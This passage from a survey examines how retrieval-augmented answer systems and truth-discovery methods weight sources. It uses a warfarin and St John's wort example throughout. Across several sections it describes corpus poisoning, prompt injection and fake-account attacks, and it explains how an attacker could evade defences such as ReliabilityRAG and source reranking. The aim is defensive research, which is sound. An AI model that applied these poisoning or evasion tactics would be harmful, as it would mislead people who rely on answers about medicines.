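But a site that isn't spam can still be wrong. Many respectable sites may link to the site of a sincere herbalist who believes that natural remedies never interfere with medicines. TrustRank scores are useful for ranking sites, but they are not probabilities, so a system can't use them as r in the odds formula. More than a third of the sites had no incoming links and got no trust.

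TrustRank also assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues name unmoderated message boards as an exception, since spammers can post links there. They also left 22 sites that hosted personal pages out of their 1,000-site test sample, because each had too many authors to be classed as good or bad as a whole. Forums are hard to classify for the same reason.

### Learning the facts and the sources together

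In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a paper from Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) judge a website by whether the facts on it are correct. Since they don't know the correct facts in advance, they start by guessing how reliable each source is. They use that guess to estimate the facts, use the estimated facts to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

A small invented table illustrates the procedure, with three websites answering four yes-or-no questions, except that website B doesn't answer the last one.

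| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | – | Yes |

The program starts by assuming that every website is right 80% of the time, so each website's answer multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4. On question 1, A and B give odds of 16 to 1 for "yes", and C reduces them to 4 to 1, or 80%. On question 2 all three agree, which gives 64 to 1, or 98%. Question 3 is 80% for "no", and question 4 is a tie.

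The program then sets each website's reliability to the average probability of its answers. For A, this is (0.80 + 0.98 + 0.80 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.77. For C, it is (0.20 + 0.98 + 0.20 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.47. The program works out the answers again with these new reliabilities.

| Round | Probability of "no" on question 4 | Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Reliability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
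| 1 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.26 |

By the third round, the program rates A's answer to question 4 as almost certain, although only two websites addressed the question and they disagreed. It favours A because A agreed with B on other questions. This would be an impressive result if A and B were honest pharmacists and C a careless blog, but every number in the table would be the same if one supplement seller owned both A and B and C were the medicines regulator.

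With yes-or-no questions, the outcome depends on the starting guess. If the program started at 0.2 instead of 0.8, it would reach the opposite solution, with A and B almost always wrong and C right three times out of four. That solution fits the table equally well, and only the assumption that most sources are mostly right rules it out.

Questions with many possible answers are easier. In the Google model, a source with accuracy A has the weight

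ln( nA / (1 − A) )

where n is the number of possible wrong answers. With n = 1 this is the weight in the warfarin example. In an illustration by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten wrong answers to choose from, the probability of "American" is 99.5%. With only one possible wrong answer, it would be 69%. Sources that make mistakes independently seldom hit on the same wrong country, but on whether a drug combination is safe, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

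The researchers applied a more complex version to 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from the web. These programs made far more errors than the websites did, so the model estimated the two kinds of error separately. Otherwise, a program that missed the "not" in the NHS's advice on St John's wort would have lowered the NHS's score. The model produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

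The scores measured something different from popularity. The researchers checked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. Forums also often scored low. One error, on Yahoo Answers, was the claim that the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones comes from New Zealand.

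### Cross-checking the sources of an answer system

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted this kind of estimation to answer systems. Their method, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate. Before anyone uses the system, a language model answers a set of test questions from one source at a time, replying "I don't know" where a source has nothing relevant. The system takes a vote on each question and sets a source's reliability, r, to the share of its answers that match the winning one. It then repeats the vote, giving each source the weight

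v = N × r − 1

where N is the number of possible answers. When a user asks a question, the system consults the most reliable sources that have something relevant, four of them in the main experiments, and takes a weighted vote.

One test used nine sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. With one bad source, RA-RAG and a plain majority vote both answered about 74% of the questions correctly. With seven bad sources, the majority vote fell to 33% and RA-RAG to 56%, as good as a system given the true reliabilities.

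RA-RAG estimates a source's reliability from its agreement with other sources. It still worked when seven of the nine sources were mostly false because the researchers had each bad source pick one of nine wrong answers at random, so the bad sources rarely agreed with each other. On a yes-or-no question, they would all have given the same wrong answer and won the vote, and RA-RAG would have rated them as reliable.

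The weights are also less cautious than the log-odds. With two possible answers, guidance at 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9 and a comment at 0.6 gets 0.2, so five comments can outvote the guidance, whereas log-odds would require eight. By default, the researchers set N to the number of sources. With guidance and eight commenters, N is nine and the weights are 7.55 and 4.4, so two comments are enough.

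Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real people, using Google News to check their claims. It estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66% and the true figure was 74%. News suits the method because many outlets cover the same events. The researchers warn that specialised topics have too few references for cross-checking, and that a reliable account may suddenly spread falsehoods if someone hacks it.

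Some later researchers avoid estimating reliability from agreement. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that gives each type of source a weight in advance, and *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes one that shows the user disagreements between sources. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) treat a document's search rank as a sign of its reliability and then look for the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other. They prove that this group is very unlikely to contain a malicious document if there are many documents, the attacker controls at most a fifth of them, and the system rarely misjudges whether documents contradict each other. Search rank is generally hard to manipulate, but a new post can rank well because of the site that hosts it, as Liu and colleagues' planted posts did.

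### When fake accounts outnumber honest sources

In *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026) measured how many fake accounts it takes to defeat this kind of estimation. They tested four methods, including ACCU, the procedure in the small table above. The fake accounts all gave the same false answer, and the methods failed once there were roughly as many fake accounts as honest sources giving the same correct answer.

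In one dataset, about 20 people had judged whether each piece of text was positive or negative, and typically 14 of them were right. When the researchers added 20 fake accounts per item, three of the methods, including ACCU, got every item wrong. In another dataset, the methods had to identify each book's authors from bookstores' listings. Typically only four bookstores gave the correct authors in the same form, and ACCU's accuracy fell from 53% to 29% with five fake accounts per book and to 6% with ten.

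An attacker therefore needs few accounts in a data void, such as a question about a newly launched herbal extract.

New accounts are a problem even without collusion, because they have no record to judge. If a system gives them the Google model's starting value of 80%, three that agree multiply the odds by 64 and outweigh guidance rated 95% reliable. Starting them at 50% is safer because it gives them no weight, but the system then also ignores a pharmacist who joined yesterday.

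A system needs about a hundred checkable claims to distinguish an account that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing, and few people post that many about drug interactions. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues extracted fewer than five facts from 74% of pages, so they combined small sources with others from the same website. On a forum, that would again give the pharmacist and the prankster the same score.

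### Copied text

People also copy without intending to deceive, and this can still make a majority vote less accurate. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) give an example with five sources that list where five researchers work. A majority vote among the first three sources gets four researchers right and ties on the fifth. The other two sources copied from the third, which is the least accurate of the three, and adding them makes the vote wrong about three researchers.

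To detect copying, their method looks for shared mistakes. Two good sources will share many correct answers because there is only one truth, but they have little reason to make the same mistake independently. If their accuracies are A₁ and A₂, the chance that they do so on a given question is

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

Two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time will give the same wrong answer only 0.16% of the time if there are 100 equally likely wrong answers, so even a few shared mistakes suggest copying. On a yes-or-no question, they will both be wrong 16% of the time, so shared mistakes are much weaker evidence of copying.

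The researchers tested the method on data from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote among the bookstores found the right authors for 71% of the books. Weighting the bookstores by accuracy raised this to 79%, and allowing only for copying between them raised it to 83%. Doing both gave 87%.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes doesn't reveal copying when the copied source is a good one, and that copying through intermediaries is harder to trace. No one had made the technique work for billions of web sources when Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues wrote their paper.

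Language models don't reliably make the correction themselves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models gave much less weight to exact repetitions. But *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when nothing contradicted a claim, models preferred several paraphrases of one piece of evidence to evidence from separate sources. A supplement seller could therefore gain more by rewording his comment eight times than by pasting it as often.

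Official sources copy each other too. If five health websites repeat one regulator's warning about St John's wort, they are closer to one source than to five. The warning is still strong because of the studies behind it, but a system that multiplied by 19 for each website would be far too confident.

### Reliability on other subjects

Because reliability varies by subject, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues use "source" to mean one website's statements about one kind of fact, such as dates of birth. But narrower subjects leave fewer facts to judge by, so a system often has to choose between a rough estimate of a site's reliability on the relevant subject and a good estimate of its reliability on a different one.

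A patient attacker can exploit this by posting correct answers to easy questions until the system rates his account at 0.95. A single comment from him calling a dangerous combination safe would then exactly cancel the official guidance.

### Anchoring the estimates to clinical guidelines

Agreement between sources can't show which side is right, but a few answers from outside can. Suppose clinical guidelines settle questions 1 and 3 in the small table, and C was right about both. If the program keeps those two answers fixed and starts from 0.8 as before, the first round gives reliabilities of 0.87 for C and 0.37 for A. In the second round, C's answer to question 4, which nobody checked, has a probability of 92%, compared with 21% without the guidelines.

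Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues did something similar by setting each website's initial score according to how well it matched Freebase, a public database of facts. This cut the average squared error of their estimates from 0.105 to 0.054. The test also took most of its correct answers from Freebase, so the improvement is probably smaller for facts that Freebase doesn't contain.

Maguluri and colleagues go further and rank sources by a record from outside the data, so that no number of unproven accounts can outvote one proven source. On a text-judging task, they ranked people by their scores on a separate qualification test, and the system got 92.7% of items right even when attacked by fake accounts that claimed to be almost certain. They ranked bookstores by how many books they listed and whether they wrote names in a standard format, and accuracy was only 63%. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava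 had already found that large, much-copied bookstores make many mistakes. An outside record has to measure knowledge of the subject as well as be hard to fake. The strict ranking also did worse than two of the ordinary methods on the text-judging task when there were few fake accounts.

Clinical guidelines come close to a qualification test for medical sources. A system could check how often an account's past claims about drug interactions agree with the guidelines, and give new accounts almost no weight until it has enough claims to compare. This would expose a group of accounts that all say warfarin and St John's wort are safe to take together, without the system having to work out whether one person runs them.

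However, the guidelines are public, so an attacker can copy them to appear reliable. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes this weakness in systems that catch fake workers with questions whose answers are already known, since the attacker may learn to recognise those questions and answer them honestly. A supplement seller could repeat the official advice on every well-known interaction and lie only about his new extract, which no guideline mentions.

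## Applying source weights to retrieved documents

Once a system has a weight for each source, it can use the weights to reorder the retrieved documents, drop some of them, or keep only the largest group that agrees, or it can pass the weights to the model. The choice affects how much harm a planted comment can do, because a comment that reordering moves from first place to fourth may still reach the model.

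### Multiplying similarity by a weight

A basic retrieval system ranks documents by their similarity to the question. It converts the question and each document into lists of numbers and compares the lists, so a forum comment that uses the patient's own words does well. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply this similarity by a fixed weight λ for the type of source:

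score = similarity × λ

The weights were chosen by judgement. Peer-reviewed papers get 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user-generated content 0.40, sources of unknown type 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The table applies these weights to the question about St John's wort and warfarin, using invented similarity scores.

| Document | Similarity | Weight | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
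|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum comment | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 | 4 |
| Supplement blog | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2 | 3 |
| Pharmacist's page of unknown type | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 3 | 5 |
| NHS page | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4 | 1 |
| Systematic review | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 5 | 2 |

The NHS page moves from fourth to first, and the commenter can't overtake it by choosing better words, because similarity can't exceed 1 and so no forum comment can score more than 0.40. But if the model receives five documents, they are the same five as before. If it receives four, the comment stays and the pharmacist's page drops out, because the rule gives unidentified sources an even lower weight than forums.

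The researchers tested the rule on 120 health documents and ten questions. They had planted false or misleading medical claims in ten of the documents, worded to resemble the questions. For each question, the system fetched 15 candidates, reranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share with planted claims fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. That is 1.2 more relevant documents per question and 0.2 fewer planted ones, so the rule apparently removed mostly harmless, off-topic pages.

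The share of planted documents fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. It can rise when the weights push down honest documents from weak sources and a planted document replaces one of them. On both questions about drug interactions, two of the five documents were planted, with or without the weights. Ten questions are too few to establish how often each outcome occurs, and the researchers didn't measure whether the final answers improved.

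The test was also easy, because every planted document was correctly labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated". If a poisoner could get the comment in the table labelled "peer-reviewed", it would score 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 and outrank the NHS page. The researchers also tried false labels and found those documents harder to suppress. Most pages on the open web carry no such label, so a program has to infer the type from the address or appearance of the page. It could easily misclassify WKNA49's rabies hoax as established news.

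An optional extra step adjusts each document's weight according to its three nearest neighbours, the documents most similar to it:

adjusted λ = λ + 0.1 × Σ (similarity to neighbour × neighbour's λ)

Adjusting a document's weight based on its nearest neighbours made little difference in the small test, but it could give forged documents more weight. For example, someone could post the NHS advice on a forum with the word "not" removed. If the post's nearest neighbours were three government pages, each with a similarity of 0.9, its weight would rise from 0.40 to 0.64.

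Giving every source of the same type the same weight is crude, even when the labels are right. A peer-reviewed report on a single patient would get 0.95, and so would a peer-reviewed systematic review of many studies. *META-RAG* (2025) describes a finer method that reranks medical articles by how reliable the evidence is, how well it agrees with other findings, and whether it applies to the patient who is asking.

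### Dropping low-authority sites

A system can also use the weights to leave documents out. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each, chosen to mix well-known sites with obscure ones. A language model scored the authority of each site from its address alone, and the system kept only the top one, three or five pages.

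Qwen3-14B, a small open model, was 58% accurate with all ten pages and 77% accurate with only the most authoritative one. When the system kept only the most relevant page, accuracy fell to 52%. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, with 51% for all ten pages, 64% for the most authoritative and 38% for the most relevant. With all ten pages, both models did little better than guessing, which would give about 50%.

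When comparing several sites at once, the models usually ranked them less accurately if they also received text from the pages. Yao and colleagues suggest that the text draws the models' attention to style, a poor guide to authority. This is an argument for judging a site before reading its pages when a system needs to resist well-written poisoned documents.

Relying on one page is risky, however, because the most authoritative site may not cover the patient's particular combination of medicines, and the system will have discarded the page that does. A service that searches only an approved collection has the same problem. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), such a service has reliable sources but can't cover every question, while open search finds material of uneven quality on almost anything.

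### Keeping the largest group that agrees

ReliabilityRAG, the method of Shen and colleagues, excludes documents without needing a weight for each source. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately. The system discards any document that produces "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
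3. The system draws a graph with one point for each document. It joins two points with a line if the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The model writes the final answer from the documents in that set.

Suppose the search returns the NHS page, a forum comment, Medsafe's page, NCCIH's page and another comment, in that order. The three official pages lead to the answer "no" and the two comments to "yes". The largest set of documents that don't contradict each other is the first, third and fourth, so the model receives only those three when it writes the final answer.

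Finding the largest set means checking every possible combination. For 20 documents there are about a million, and checking them takes milliseconds. Answering from each document separately takes longer. With ten documents and Mistral 7B, another small open model, the typical time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

Shen and colleagues' guarantee against planted documents depends on precise conditions. Let k be the number of documents and m the number of honest ones. At most a fifth of the k documents may be planted, and the contradiction detector's errors must be independent and stay within two limits:

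ε₁ < μ / m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ) e m)

Here ε₁ is the chance that the detector reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ is the chance that it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one. The constant μ lies between 0 and ½, δ lies between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. If the conditions hold and k is large enough, the chance that a planted document is included shrinks exponentially as k grows.

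With 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = ¼, the detector may miss up to about 25% of real contradictions but must raise false alarms on fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs. The false-alarm limit becomes stricter as the number of documents grows, but the method tolerates more false alarms in practice. In simulations with ten documents and a false-alarm rate of 5%, planted documents hardly ever got through until there were more than about three.

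The proof assumes that honest documents agree, so a real disagreement between them uses up the allowance for false alarms. This happens, for example, when a patient's truthful report that he felt fine contradicts the NHS page.

In one set of tests, the researchers replaced one of ten documents with a false text that supported a wrong answer. They call this corpus poisoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news.

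| Model and method | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no defence | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 64 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no defence | 64 | 51 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 67 | 68 |

Against prompt injection, where the replacement text contained instructions on what to answer, ReliabilityRAG raised GPT-4o mini's scores from 49% and 64% to 70% and 76%. When there is no attack, the method does little harm, and it even helped the two smaller models. These are good results, but each attack changed only one document in ten.

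### Three posts against two official pages

The method fails when weak sources outnumber strong ones. Suppose the search returns the NHS page first and Medsafe's page second, followed by three forum posts by people who took the herb with warfarin and felt fine. If the model is asked to answer from one post alone, it is likely to turn "I was fine" into "yes, you can". Each official page then contradicts all three posts, which puts six lines in the graph.

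The two official pages form one consistent set, and the three posts form another. The defence keeps the larger set, so the model writes its answer from the posts and doesn't receive the official advice. A system with no defence would have done better because it would have passed all five documents to the model. The official pages rank higher, but the defence uses rank only to break ties, so they would have been kept if there had been two posts instead of three.

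Three posts out of five is far more than the fifth that the proof allows. But that share isn't unusual in search results for a question that people discuss on forums, and it can occur without a poisoner. A poisoner could also arrange it cheaply, since Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts for $14.

Shen and colleagues mention a possible remedy that they did not test, which is to choose the consistent set with the greatest total weight instead of the one with the most documents. With the source-type weights above, the two official pages would total 1.80 and beat three posts, which would total 1.20, but five posts would total 2.00 and beat the official pages. With log-odds weights and the invented reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 from the earlier warfarin example, it would take 15 posts to outweigh two official pages, which would still be cheap to buy.

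### Drawing documents at random

A second version of ReliabilityRAG does use weights. It is mainly for long lists, because checking every combination of 50 documents would take far too long. The system draws two documents at random, with higher-weighted ones more likely to be drawn, and the model answers from that pair. After 20 draws, the system builds the contradiction graph from the answers.

In the main tests, each document's weight was 10% lower than the weight of the one ranked just above it. For the five documents in the warfarin example, that gives the two official pages 46% of the total weight and the three posts 54%. Both documents in a draw would be official 22% of the time, and both would be posts 29% of the time. The posts would still have the advantage because a 10% drop per rank is too small to offset the extra post.

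Weighting documents by source type would do better. The official pages would have 60% of the weight, so 36% of draws would contain two official pages, 16% two posts, and 48% one of each. In the mixed draws, the outcome would depend mainly on which source the model relied on.

The paper also proves a guarantee for this version. If planted documents hold a share η of the total weight, a draw of two documents contains none of them with probability (1 − η)². Even if the final step can cope with planted text in nearly half the draws, this probability must exceed one half, so η must be below 29%. With two official pages weighted 0.90 each, one planted post weighted 0.40 holds 18% of the total weight, and two such posts hold 31%. The guarantee therefore covers one planted post but not two.

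The weights help most when the poisoned document ranks low. Shen and colleagues tested prompt injection on Mistral 7B with 50 retrieved documents. When the planted document ranked last, it got into the final set on 0.8% of questions, and accuracy was 72%, the same as without an attack. When it ranked first, it got in on 61% of questions and accuracy fell to 54%.

They also tried an attack designed to evade the contradiction detector. The planted document contained an instruction to answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false. The detector rarely classifies this as contradicting "A", and a planted document in first place was now accepted on 72% of questions. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually answered with A. The same attack may do more harm with medical advice. "Some people should avoid the combination, but many take both safely" might pass as consistent with the NHS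 page, and a patient who hopes to take both will remember the second half.

### Labels that the model can read

Another approach is to give the model every document and tell it how credible each one is. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) puts a label of high, medium or low credibility before each document. The label combines relevance, date and source, and a poor rating on any one of these can lower it. A recent forum comment that answers the question exactly would therefore still get "low" if the system rates forums as unreliable.

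The researchers first tried this on models with no special training. On 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with three quarters of the articles fake, labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23% to 41%. Llama 2 13B improved only from 20% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

They then fine-tuned several models on examples in which the answer came with an explanation that referred to the labels. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 21% to 44%. But a control model trained on similar examples without labels or explanations scored 38%, so much of the improvement on this test probably came from the extra practice at answering questions.

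Pan and colleagues argue that labelling weak documents is better than discarding them because credibility ratings are often wrong, and a discarded document may contain the answer. On the news questions, the control model scored 41% when the researchers discarded low-rated documents, so the advantage of labelling was small. It was larger on questions that require facts from several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, where the control model scored 35% with discarding and the specially trained model scored 51% with labels.

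The quality of the labels mattered even more. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, the specially trained Llama 2 7B scored 34% with automatic labels and 63% with labels that correctly identified the useful passages.

### Reducing the model's attention

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, change how the model processes the documents, without retraining it. As a language model writes, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes to the next. These weights add up to one, and many separate units called attention heads calculate their own. CrAM multiplies the weights on a document's tokens by a scaled credibility score:

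scaled score = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

where s is the document's credibility. It then rescales the attention weights so that they add up to one again.

Suppose the NHS page has a credibility of 9, a blog 6 and a forum comment 3. Their scaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose also that an attention head originally gave 20% of its attention to the question, 20% to the NHS page, 20% to the blog and 40% to the comment. Applying these scores would change that to 40% for the question, 40% for the NHS page, 20% for the blog and none for the comment.

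In the heads it alters, the method always gives the least credible document zero weight, even if that document is highly credible. For example, if two official pages score 9 for credibility and a hospital leaflet scores 8, the leaflet would get zero weight.

CrAM alters only the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, the researchers blocked a false document in one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell, averaged over 100 questions. When they instead altered every head in Llama 3 8B, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 37% to 22%.

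The next table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the model received four ordinary documents and one false document. With only the four ordinary documents, its accuracy was 64.3%.

| Method | With perfect credibility scores | With scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores written in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring documents excluded | – | 57.7% |
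| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

With perfect scores, CrAM completely undid the damage, but a system with such scores could delete the false document instead. With realistic scores, CrAM beat exclusion by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and two sets of questions, a small gain for a method that needs access to the model's internal workings.

### Tests from 2026

Even that small advantage may not be general. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested CrAM on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions that require facts from several documents. A language model supplied the credibility scores. CrAM gave fewer exactly correct answers than exclusion in seven of nine comparisons, the same number in one and more in one. With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, CrAM scored 33% and exclusion 39%.

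Their own method scores individual facts instead of whole documents. It breaks each document into short statements such as "St John's wort – reduces the effect of – warfarin", and a language model rates how credible each one is. The system builds its answer from statements that are credible and relevant. This would suit forum threads, where one dangerous reply may be among nineteen good ones. On the same HotpotQA test, the method got 40%, only slightly more than exclusion, and 53% with perfect credibility scores.

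A model that rates a statement this way relies on what it learned in training, so it has no information for checking a claim about a newly launched herbal extract.

Asking a model to consider trustworthiness before it answers may do very little. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which this step raised the open model gpt-oss-20b's score from 85.03 to 85.19 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model already did well on those questions, so it had limited room to improve.

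Another difficulty is that stronger models may not use the retrieved documents much. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced, on scientific questions with a mix of useful and useless documents. GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically came from its training. It scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the cited documents supported its answers, compared with 0.76 for the researchers' own system, which they designed to keep to the documents.

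This habit could protect the patient on warfarin, since a model that had learned about the interaction might ignore a planted comment. But it also means careful source weighting may have little effect on what the model writes. An answer could cite the NHS page but take its details from something the model learned years ago, perhaps from a forum.

### What companies disclose

The published methods have explicit weights that anyone can criticise, but how commercial products weight sources is much harder to find out. Google has published standards for health pages and has said that AI Overviews limits user-generated content, but neither includes weights. A reader can't tell whether an NHS page counts for twice as much as a forum comment or a hundred times as much, or what happens when three comments disagree with the page.

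*SourceBench* (2026) scored the quality of the sources that answer systems cite. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 89.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 79.4, while the results of an ordinary Google search scored 79.9. By this measure, some answer systems chose no better sources than the search engine alone. The published scores cover five categories, including factual questions and shopping, but health is not a separate category.

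Citation scores are also indirect evidence about weighting. A product may cite good pages because it gives them more weight, or because its search engine returned only good pages. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give a product the same question and documents and change only the apparent source. Outsiders can do that with an open model, but with a commercial search product they usually can't control which pages it retrieves.

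## Whether language models take account of who is speaking

Researchers have tested this on models whose input they control. They give a model two conflicting statements, change only the source named for each, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model gives sources different weights, even though nobody assigned those weights.

### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models conflicting statements about invented subjects, because a model that had learned about a real subject in training might ignore both statements. They changed one detail at a time in tables describing 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October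 1986 and the other gave it as 14 August 1987. Everything else matched, so the model had no way to work out the right date.

The researchers invented the sources too, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and a social media user called @AthleticStub3286. The model had to choose answer A or B, and they recorded the probability it gave to each. Their measure of source preference is

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

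A model might give the 1986 date a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when that date comes from the registry and the other date comes from @AthleticStub3286. Its preference for the registry on that pair would be 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, because many models tend to choose the first or the second table whatever it contains.

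Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference for the larger figure disappeared, so the models weren't simply choosing the bigger number. Academic titles made little difference.

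A designer would choose roughly this ranking for a question about warfarin. The models were much worse at recognising when they had too little information to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was plainly correct for two tables without sources, only one of the 13 models gave it an average probability above one half.

Asking a model which source is more credible isn't a reliable substitute for testing which source it chooses. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with choices in 195 cases, covering 15 pairs of source types for each model. In 139 cases the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

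### Two copies count for more than two sources

The researchers then set one government table against either matching tables from different social media users or the same table repeated by one user. They measured how far each arrangement moved the models' preference compared with a single social media table.

| What the model received from social media | Sources | Copies of the table | Average shift, in percentage points |
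|---|---|---|---|
| A table from each of two users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| The same user's table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |
| One table with two users named above it | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |

All the models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, but kept to the government's answer when the table appeared once under two names.

The models responded strongly to a second copy of the table, but attributing the two copies to different users added less than four points. This is nearly the opposite of how they should respond under the odds rule.

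Duplicates in an answer system's search results can therefore do harm even when every source label is correct. If the search returns the comment "Took both for six months and was fine" from both the original forum and a site that copies forum threads, the model may give the comment more weight than the NHS page. A supplement seller might therefore only need to get one favourable comment repeated, rather than invent several satisfied customers.

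The result is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that most models give much less weight to exact repetitions. The set-up may explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter, so their models could not reason about where the tables came from, and the researchers acknowledge that other ways of testing could give different results. Models that reason before answering might notice that two tables carry the same username.

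The researchers asked the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions helped only a little. They reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers took Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and trained a copy of it (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher) by reducing the loss

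L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition ‖ student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer a prompt containing a repeated table the way the teacher answered when the table appeared once.

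The training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals, but the effect carried over to government and social media sources. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the shift caused by repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points when an unattributed table competed with a government one, a 79.2% reduction that the paper reports as its best result. Against social media, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The training also weakened the model's useful preference for government over no source, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points when measured without repetition.

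The method makes a model more consistent with its earlier preferences, whatever those were. Before training, this model favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points, which would give a patient little protection. Schuster and colleagues also point out that deleting duplicates would solve the problem in their experiment. Deleting them is harder on the open web, where the same story appears in different words.

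### Real names

Earlier research hid the source altogether. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of real web paragraphs that disagreed on a contentious question, for example whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They removed web addresses and dates, then counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone to a paragraph generally didn't make the answer agree with it more often, and sometimes had the opposite effect. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question made agreement noticeably more frequent.

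A text's relevance is a poor reason to be persuaded by it, because the writer controls how relevant it is. But these models are old, and they received no source information, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used it.

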